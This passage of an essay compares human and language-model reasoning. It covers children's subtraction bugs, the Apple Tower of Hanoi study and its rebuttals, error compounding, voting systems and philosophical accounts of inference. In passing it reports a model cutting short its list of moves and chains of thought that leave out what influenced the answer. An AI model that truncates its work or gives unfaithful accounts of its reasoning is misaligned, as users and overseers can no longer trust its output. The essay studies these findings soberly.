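The account is a proposal, though, and it doesn't fully explain why the same steps work for numbers she has never seen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, thinks that people also have abstract rules. In 1999, he and his colleagues played syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga" to seven-month-old babies. The babies then paid more attention to new syllables in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe", than to new syllables in the familiar one. Marcus recounts in *A knockout blow for LLMs?* that the standard networks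 of the time could not extend a pattern in this way.

### Children who follow the wrong steps

A person working on paper may still follow the wrong procedure. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton published an analysis of subtraction tests from more than 1,300 schoolchildren. Many of the wrong answers came from slightly faulty versions of the school method rather than from carelessness. The children often followed their versions so consistently that a computer program could reproduce their wrong answers digit by digit.

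One of these faults, which Brown and Burton called bugs, appears only when a child has to borrow from a zero. In 307 − 148, the 7 is smaller than the 8, and there are no tens to borrow. The correct method is to exchange one of the three hundreds for nine tens and ten units. A child with the bug changes the 0 to a 9 and the 7 to 17, but leaves the 3 as it is.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
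| 307 after correct borrowing | 2 | 9 | 17 |
| 307 after the child's borrowing | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Subtract 148 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Child's answer | 2 | 5 | 9 |

The child's answer is 100 too large. She would get 52 − 38 right, so a teacher who gave her only problems without zeros would think she had mastered the method. She could find the mistake by adding 259 and 148, which gives 407, not 307, but children with bugs evidently don't make this check, or don't act on it.

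Kurt VanLehn, who worked with Brown, explained many bugs as repairs. When a child reaches a point that the method, as she remembers it, doesn't cover, she improvises, for example by skipping a step. VanLehn also found that bugs are often unstable, so the same child could show one bug on a first test and a different one a few days later.

These children do follow a procedure, because the bug works the same way whatever the other digits are. Many of them fail at the last part of the critics' description, which is to notice and correct the error. The young street vendors in Recife had similar trouble when they tried to use written methods from school.

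### Moving disks between pegs

The best-known evidence that models can't follow a procedure comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. The dispute that followed was mostly about one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

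Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, but the procedure is simple. With an even number of disks, the player can alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (or from the last peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The models had to write out the whole list of moves. The table shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's approximate success rate with a chain of thought, beside the rate we would expect if it had a constant 99.9% chance of getting each move right.

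| Disks | Moves | Expected success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | Nearly always right |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | Right less than 80% of the time |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | Almost never right |

A small, constant chance of error at each move can't explain a fall this steep. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and the model failed slightly earlier. Claude usually went wrong after about four moves in a puzzle about ferrying three pairs of people across a river, which takes only 11 moves.

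A further test bears most directly on the pencil-and-paper argument. The researchers put the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. The models still failed at about the same number of disks as before. The same happened with a less familiar puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers.

### Were the puzzles fair?

Lawsen (2025) quickly replied to the study in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which the AI model Claude Opus largely drafted. The reply pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, yet the Apple team had counted the models' failures on these unsolvable versions. It also calculated that each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the models' limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks, which need about 41,000, but not for 13, which need about 82,000.

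In response to both points, the Apple team revised the paper to leave out the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers of more than 12 disks. The main result still holds, because models already failed on the river puzzle with three pairs, and listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens. Marcus reports in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper that people can't stop talking about* that Lawsen later acknowledged writing the reply as a joke.

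Lawsen also suggested that some models had stopped on purpose. In one replication, a model's output ended partway through the list, with a note that the pattern continued and the rest was omitted to avoid a long answer. Scoring this as a failure to reason would be a mistake. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first error with eight disks typically came around move 40, so deliberate shortening could explain that error only if it began very early.

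Lawsen's most interesting test was to ask models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with high accuracy, though in only a few trials. The Apple team replied that a teacher who asks for an integral by hand wants to test the student's understanding, not to get the answer. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, adds that a model may have retrieved the program, which is widely available online.

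The program shows that a model can produce the general method and not just a list of moves for a familiar number of disks, but it doesn't show that the model could have carried the method out. Writing a program for a computer to run is like a person using a calculator instead of paper, so a fair comparison would allow such tools for both people and models or for neither.

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, criticised the study in a post titled *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. A reader commented that children can often solve the puzzle with a real toy, but that writing down an error-free list of moves is a different task. The toy always shows where every disk is, whereas the models had to keep track of the positions while they wrote the list.

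### "People fail too"

Defenders of the models also argued that people would do no better. *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a commentary on the dispute, includes the remark that a person given a few hours would fail the largest puzzles too. Marcus concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

His answer is that we should expect more of machines than of ourselves. Cars have more stamina than people, and we built calculators because they don't make our mistakes. This is a sensible standard for a tool we want to rely on. But a calculator meets it, and hardly anyone thinks calculators reason. People do reason and still fall short of it, so a model's failure to meet it can't show that the model doesn't reason.

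Marcus has a better argument about causes, which is that people often lose their place because their memory is small, but a computer has gigabytes of memory, so its failure must have another explanation. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead researchers on the Apple study, told Marcus that the models' written steps were not logical and that giving them the algorithm didn't help. He said the team's argument had never assumed that people have no limits. The Apple team tested no people, so to find out whether these failures distinguish models from people, someone would have to give people the same algorithm and ask them for the same list, with paper but no disks.

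### Two thousand steps and a million

Later studies looked for the cause of the failures. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words with a number for each. The models then received the words one at a time and had to keep a running total of their numbers. The task didn't require them to plan or to recall anything from training.

Most of the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best in this test had less than an even chance of reaching the fifteenth word without a mistake. If p is the chance of getting each step right and never changes, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no errors is:

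ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step of a procedure succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing every step correctly falls to about 50% after 69 steps for p = 0.99 and after 693 steps for p = 0.999. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test therefore allows a run about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

In reality, p didn't stay the same. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes later on, and larger models were no less prone to this. A network trained to continue a text will tend to continue one full of errors with more errors. The researchers say that people, by contrast, usually get better at a task as they repeat it, but they didn't test any people either.

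The effect disappeared in the tested models that reason in writing before each answer. These models could also add many more numbers when they received many words at once. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Large models that answered directly failed with more than about six numbers. Adding is easier than moving disks in one respect, because a model can add the numbers in groups and in any order.

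Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and wrote only the next move and the new position. A program passed the new position to the next call.

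The program also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right move wins is:

1 / [1 + ((1 − p) / p)³]

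If the model picks the right move 99.9% of the time (p = 0.999), a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. With voting, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion decisions, so the chance of any error in the whole run is about 0.1%, provided that the model's errors are independent. They mostly were, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

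This helps explain the Apple result. Meyerson and colleagues found that errors per move hardly increased with the number of disks when the model was given the current position at each move. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had failed in the Apple study, had the lowest error rate of the commercial models they compared. So these models could carry out the steps, and their difficulty was probably in keeping track of the position through one long response.

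The million-step system works much like the process Rumelhart and his colleagues described in 1986, taking a fresh look at the page for every step. A critic can object that the program followed the procedure, not the model, because the program controlled when to query the model again and when to move on, whereas a person with a pencil does that herself. But people also need such arrangements when the work gets long enough. In the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony produced enormous tables of logarithms by dividing the work among dozens of people, most of whom only had to add and subtract. Two groups worked separately so that he could compare their results.

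### What still differs?

None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, and the number of steps models can follow has been rising quickly, so GPT-5's figure of 2,176 is probably out of date. Some differences between people and models have more to do with how they learn than with how many steps they can follow, and those are likely to last longer.

People and models can both follow a new procedure from instructions alone. The words and numbers in Sinha's experiment were new to the models, but even these models from 2025 needed only an explanation and a few examples to follow the procedure, at least for short runs. A child who learns to borrow across a zero can keep that skill for life, but current models still lose the instructions when a conversation ends unless someone saves them or trains the model further.

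Building a method into the model itself takes a lot of training. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) trained a small version of Llama 3.2 to multiply four- to six-digit numbers by a single digit. They trained it first on the separate skills, such as multiplying two digits or finding the third digit of a number, and then on 1,800 worked examples of the whole method. It got 42.1% of the multiplications right, compared with 13.5% for a version trained only on the worked examples.

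The model had mastered each separate skill almost perfectly. If it had combined them without making further errors, it should have solved about 90% of five-digit problems, so most of its errors came from combining the steps. A child with a subtraction bug has a similar problem, since she can borrow and subtract but makes mistakes when she has to do both together. According to the same paper, a model that passes the calculation to an outside program often reaches 100% accuracy.

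This was a small model from 2024, and the largest models do far better. But they too learn from trillions of tokens, while Alex Warstadt and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The amount of practice is one of the clearest differences between people and current models.

The evidence on whether models notice their own mistakes has changed more. Asking the older kind of model to check its answers only partly stopped errors from leading to more errors. The reasoning models in Sinha's study didn't have this problem, but perhaps not because they found their errors, since their written reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. In a 2025 study, Ken Tsui found that models often corrected a mistake when it came from the user but not when the same mistake was in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the mistake removed most of this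 difference, which suggests that the models could correct themselves but often didn't, like an adult who could check her subtraction by adding but doesn't bother.

A person also has to recognise when a shortcut isn't good enough. The models that Nikankin and colleagues studied couldn't switch to a step-by-step procedure, because they had to answer in one forward pass. Reasoning models can write out steps, and many current systems can run a program, so the lack of an alternative is a limitation of older models and of tests that forbid one. The models the Apple team tested were still poor at judging how much effort a problem needed. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less, although they had room for much more. On easy puzzles they often found the right answer early and then explored wrong ones.

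## Which standards of reasoning would exclude people too?

A critic might require a reasoner to notice when a shortcut has failed, follow an exact algorithm, use a human method, give answers that don't change with the wording, rely on a single underlying mechanism, or have some grasp of why the conclusion follows. We can check whether a requirement involves a double standard by applying it to four cases: an adult who adds 36 and 59 in her head, the same adult with paper, a model that answers in one forward pass, and a model that writes a chain of thought.

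### An algorithm that is right for every input

Readers who conclude from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models don't reason seem to hold that reasoning requires an exact algorithm. Someone who adds by an exact algorithm doesn't need luck to get sums right, even sums nobody has done before, while someone who combines rough rules may get the next sum wrong.

Taken literally, this standard excludes everyone. No adult can add two numbers of a million digits each in their head, and anyone who tried it on paper would almost certainly make a mistake. A supporter of the standard can answer that the person would get the right sum with enough time and no slips, but then we need to know which of the person's wrong answers are slips.

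The philosopher Saul Kripke explained why this is hard in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and made up a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All her past answers fit both plus and quus, so they don't show that she ought to answer 125 rather than 5 to 68 + 57. She may tend to answer 125, but people also tend to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If people's tendencies determined which function they compute, someone who always forgot to carry would be correctly computing a different function. We call those answers mistakes because we already assume that the person is trying to add. Kripke thought the same was true of machines, since a real machine can break down, and what counts as a breakdown depends on what its designer intended.

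A finite set of answers, some of them wrong, doesn't settle which function a person or a network computes. A critic who excuses an adult's errors as slips but counts Llama3-8B's 3% of wrong additions against it therefore needs a reason beyond the wrong answers themselves. One reason is that the network gets the same additions wrong every time, while a person may not repeat a slip.

L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that the rules of good reasoning come from ordinary people's intuitions about particular inferences, which theorists then make systematic. If so, no experiment can show that ordinary people lack the competence those rules describe. Any errors psychologists find must have another cause, such as a misleading question, a lack of schooling, or an experimenter who applied the wrong rule.

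If Cohen is right that the rules of logic derive from human intuitions, and not from those of models, we can presume that people are competent but need evidence that models are. That difference would be principled, not a double standard. But his premise is doubtful. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that many people would endorse the gambler's fallacy even after reflection, though endorsing it doesn't make black more likely after a run of red. Without the premise, people's competence also needs evidence, as it clearly does for children who borrow incorrectly from a zero in subtraction.

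Under the best version of the standard, a reasoner must use an exact algorithm but may make slips in carrying it out. An adult doing arithmetic meets this standard on paper, and also in her head if she rounds or splits the numbers. Llama3-8B doesn't meet it in one forward pass, but a model that writes out the school method and follows it does.

### The human method

People are the only reasoners everyone agrees on, so it is easy to use human methods as the test for reasoning. Few critics say outright that a reasoner must use those methods, but some argue that because models don't reason as people do, they only produce something like reasoning.

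This step is an example of what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. In the 2026 version of their paper, published in *Computational Linguistics*, they consider the objection that people are the natural standard of comparison, since models also learn from text that people wrote. They answer that researchers can use human abilities to decide what to look for first without requiring every reasoner to have them. If an ability were defined partly by its physical make-up, no computer could have it, however it worked, and there would be nothing to test by experiment.

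It is also unclear which method of adding counts as the human one. Adults recall sums, count, split numbers and round them, and some children learn to add by picturing the beads of an abacus. A standard based on the most common method would exclude those children. If the standard instead allowed any method that some person uses, the critic would have to say what recalling, counting and picturing beads have in common that a network's rules lack.

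One possible answer is that people have methods that work for new sums. Millière and Rathkopf agree with the critic on this point. They would call a model competent at addition only if it had learned a robust strategy that generalises. In a preprint of the paper, they add that a giant lookup table of memorised sums wouldn't qualify, because it would be no use for a sum that isn't in it. Likewise, a child who had memorised that 6 + 9 is 15, along with a hundred similar facts, but couldn't work out any other sum would not yet know how to add.

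The bag of heuristics is between a general strategy and a lookup table. Llama3-8B can do far more sums than it could if each one needed its own neuron, but perhaps only with numbers that fit into one token. A critic can therefore reject the mechanism without chauvinism by objecting to its narrow range rather than its strangeness.

### Answers that don't depend on content

An argument's validity doesn't depend on its subject. If all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whether the argument is about apples or planets. A system that accepts it for apples but rejects it for planets must be responding to something other than its logic. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used similar reasoning when they took falling scores on altered school problems as a sign that models don't reason logically.

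People fail this standard too, as belief bias and the street vendors' poor results on bare sums show. Models fail it because the wording of a problem affects their accuracy even when they write out their steps.

A system whose answers depend on content may still have a mechanism that ignores content. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe research that found a circuit in language models that correctly evaluates syllogisms by their form. Other mechanisms in the same models respond to how plausible the sentences are, and these can outweigh the circuit. For example, a model is less likely to accept the argument "all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than a valid argument that all apples are fruits, even though the first argument is also valid if there are apples.

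The same thing happens when models balance parentheses. Rai and colleagues found in 2025 that unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones, and that strengthening the reliable ones could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

This resembles Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's account of people, in which they have both a rule about logic and a rule about plausibility, and sometimes follow the plausibility rule instead of the logical one. If having the logical rule is enough for a person to count as reasoning, it should be enough for a model. A standard that requires answers to be free of any influence from content would exclude both people and models.

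A critic could set a weaker standard, that a reasoner should be less influenced by an argument's content than models are. But that standard puts people and models on the same scale, and in 2023 Google's larger PaLM 2 models already reasoned more logically than people about syllogisms.

### One mechanism behind the whole ability

In people, related abilities usually come together. Someone who can explain how to add can normally also add, and can spot another person's mistake. This makes it natural to suppose that a single thing, the person's understanding of addition, produces all these abilities, and that a patchwork of separate tricks would only imitate understanding. Queloz and Beckmann call this supposition the "monophonic paradigm". They discuss understanding rather than reasoning, but critics can likewise demand that reasoning have a single source.

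They compare a language model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel arrives, reads the notes on a shared table, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors have expert knowledge, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury has to deliver one verdict on the last day. Each panel stands for a layer of the network, and the notes stand for the information that one layer passes to the next.

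Some of the evidence comes from GPT-2, an early language model. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched it twenty times for a small circuit that could do a task with all other connections masked, and found several with little overlap. This shows that each circuit is sufficient, but not that the intact model uses all of them. More direct evidence comes from a task in which GPT-2 works out that a sentence about Mary and John, where John gives a drink to someone, should end with "Mary". When researchers suppress one of the attention heads that copy the name, other heads in later layers take over.

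People's arithmetic doesn't have a single mechanism either. In 1997, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described two patients with brain damage. One was much worse at multiplying than at subtracting, and the other had the opposite pattern. Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain also does many things at once, and that different parts of it can do the same job. They reply that treating a person as having one understanding works in practice, because internal coordination and aids such as pen and paper integrate her abilities.

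A model can have one of these abilities without another more easily than a person can. Claude described carrying the 1 but added by another method. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which the first and third lines rhyme. But when it completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third with "soft", although it could also say that the two words don't rhyme. People have similar gaps. Many are sure they understand how a familiar device works until someone asks them to explain it. So the literal standard excludes all four cases, and people and models differ in degree on the weaker standard that abilities should go together.

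The standard also encourages what Queloz and Beckmann call the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". Someone who commits it finds that an answer depends partly on a simple heuristic that would be unreliable alone, and concludes that the answer doesn't come from a reliable mechanism. But Claude computes 36 + 59 by two paths that together give the sum, though neither does alone. The heuristics are parts of the mechanism, so the mechanism can be reliable even if each heuristic alone is not.

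Queloz and Beckmann think it is often sound to infer from a person's use of a heuristic that they lack understanding. If a pupil adds whenever a problem says "more", his teacher can reasonably doubt that he understands the problem, because he uses the rule instead of working it out. An adult who estimates a total to check her exact answer also uses a heuristic, but it is part of a sound method, so the same inference would be wrong about her. This doesn't show that every bag of heuristics is sound. Two rough estimates can share the same error, so researchers have to test how the heuristics work in combination.

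### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian describes a gloomy man who, whenever he thinks he is having fun, immediately thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. Boghossian contrasts such cases with someone who remembers that it rained last night and concludes that the streets are wet.

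According to Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, someone making an inference takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. Philosophers call this requirement the taking condition. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) wants a notion of inference under which people can have good or bad reasons and be responsible for how well they reason. Digestion can also go well or badly, but nobody is to blame for it in the same way, because it isn't something a person does. He excludes machines because we might blame a machine's designers or users but not the machine.

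An obvious difficulty is that people seldom stop to consider whether wet streets follow from rain. Boghossian replies that a person can tacitly take her premises to support her conclusion. Someone who has learned to unlock her phone no longer thinks about the steps, but her knowledge of them still guides her, and she can recall them if something goes wrong. Similarly, a person who infers quickly can still put "so" before her conclusion.

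A second difficulty goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion, and that this taking is another belief. She would then have to infer from it that she may draw the conclusion, which would require a further taking, and so on forever. Shea describes the problem as how to satisfy the condition without such an explicit extra belief. Boghossian's answer is that general intentions can guide people without any inference. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left does so without first inferring that she should.

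Other philosophers would drop the condition, as Wright (2012) recommends in his reply to Boghossian. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that it can't account for all the knowledge we think people gain by inference. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, holds that people regularly infer things without representing what they are responding to or why. If she is right, a strict form of the condition excludes much human inference.

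The tacit form includes people again, but it makes it harder to explain why models are excluded. Boghossian includes young children, partly because they seem to understand "so" early. Models use "so" and "therefore" fluently, though this is weak evidence of what goes on inside them because their written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer. Boghossian instead excludes models because we don't hold machines responsible, which has little to do with whether they add by heuristics. He also says he is stipulating the sense of inference that interests him, so his view allows for other senses in which a machine might infer.

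Several accounts of inference are less demanding. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold that a system takes its premises to support its conclusion, at least implicitly, if rules built into its architecture guide it from one thought to the next. In *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, Melis (2026) describes an unreflective kind of taking that animals might share with people. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) describes a continuum from mere causation to inference, with conscious inference in language at the far end.

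Buckner's *Rational Inference* (2019) gives a particularly undemanding account of inference in animals and infants without language. On his view, an animal can infer what to do by judging that its situation resembles others in which an action was appropriate. The judgement is rational if the features the animal compares suit the environment, much as Gigerenzer says of heuristics. Buckner also looks for evidence that animals respond to how good the match is, which would give them some control over their judgements.

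An adult's quick estimate would easily count as inference on Buckner's account. It is less clear whether a forward pass would. A network also responds to similarities, but Buckner's account concerns agents with reasons for acting, and it isn't obvious that a network completing "36 + 59 =" has any. Nearly all human inference therefore meets the lower standards, but it remains unclear whether the models meet them.

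### General methods, and knowing when one fails

Queloz and Beckmann argue that we can't avoid asking what models understand. They give the example of a doctor who asks a model to diagnose a puzzling patient. She is asking because the case is unusual, so the model's score of 95% on a medical test doesn't show whether she should trust this answer. She needs to know whether the model has a method that works for cases unlike those it has encountered, and it would help if the model could detect when that method had failed.

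A model can score well using a method that isn't general. Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 to sort film reviews into positive and negative. It did this reliably, but it used actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Swapping in another actor's name often reversed its classification.

A model's failures can also mislead people about what it has learned. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on turn-by-turn descriptions of Manhattan taxi routes. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some implied streets that couldn't exist, and it did badly when the researchers kept forcing it to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having a true map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas report in forthcoming work that they recovered an accurate map from the network's internal activity. They traced the errors to the step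 that locates the taxi on the map, which became unreliable on long trips and detours. A person who knows a city well but has lost track of where she is could make the same kind of mistake.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general its internal mechanism is, from its hold, which is how reliably that mechanism controls the answer. The taxi network had a deep enough map, but the map didn't control its answers reliably enough.

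Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found evidence that training in written reasoning mainly improves a model's control over when it uses its abilities. They sorted the steps in a reasoning model's chain of thought into a few kinds, such as planning, checking and backtracking. The base model from which the reasoning model was built already contained the activity patterns for these steps, but was bad at choosing when to use them. When a simple program chose each next step and steered the base model towards it, most of the difference in performance between the two models disappeared. Queloz and Beckmann call this problem the "orchestration gap" and think current models still coordinate their abilities less reliably than people do. They support this mainly with examples of odd failures, so it isn't clear how large the gap is.

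The adult who adds in her head partly meets the standard. She can round numbers she has never added before and may notice that an answer is too small, but she soon runs out of working memory. With paper she usually meets it in full, though many children don't. In one forward pass, a model cannot check its answer and try again. With a chain of thought, a model can follow unfamiliar procedures for many steps, but it often overlooks its own mistakes.

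### What people can do and what they usually do

The table applies the standards to the four cases. The third column describes Llama3-8B, and the last describes reasoning models from around 2025.

| Standard | Adult in her head | Adult with paper | One forward pass | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for every input | No | No | No | No |
| Exact algorithm, apart from slips | If she rounds or splits | Yes | No | If it follows an exact method |
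| Human method | Yes | Yes | No | In what it writes |
| Unaffected by content or wording | No | No | No | No |
| One mechanism | No | No | No | No |
| Takes premises to support conclusion (Boghossian) | Yes, often tacitly | Yes | No | No |
| Infers in a less demanding sense | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| General methods, and notices failures | Partly | Usually | No | Partly |

Anyone who holds one of the standards with "No" in every column has to accept that people don't reason either. The critic's strongest reply is that the table treats the adults in the first and second columns as different people. If being a reasoner depends on what someone can do, an adult is still a reasoner when she answers by feel, just as a French speaker still knows French while speaking English.

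Boghossian makes a similar point against the philosopher Mark Richard. Richard thinks that in most adult inference, a process we don't observe produces the conclusion, and we are responsible only for whether we keep it. Boghossian replies that we can decide whether to keep it only if we can reason explicitly about whether it follows. On Richard's own account, then, we are responsible for our unreflective conclusions because we can reason explicitly when we need to.

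This reply changes the second premise of the double-standard argument from "a system that solves a task by combining heuristics isn't reasoning" to "a system that can only combine heuristics isn't a reasoner." Ordinary adults would meet the new standard even if most of their thinking were heuristic, so the charge of a double standard no longer applies.

But the critic must then judge models by what they can do as well, and a single forward pass shows only what a model did on one occasion. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers, without writing anything. They asked it what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into jars. It favoured the wrong answer, "jars", after a few repetitions and the right one, "glow sticks", after more, so its early failure didn't show that it couldn't solve the problem.

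The word "can" also needs limits. A newborn can do algebra in the sense that she may learn it in fifteen years, and a model could acquire many abilities with further training. It seems fair to count only what a person or model can do now, with the aids they normally have. Those aids include paper for an adult and a chain of thought for most current models. Programs and calculators are harder to classify, but the rule should be the same for people and models.

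The reply also doesn't show that the adult is reasoning when she gets 95 by feel. She may be able to reason through the sum without doing so, just as someone who can swim isn't always swimming. If the critic says that a model isn't reasoning when it adds by heuristics, the same may be true of the adult, and the difference between them has to lie in what else they can do.
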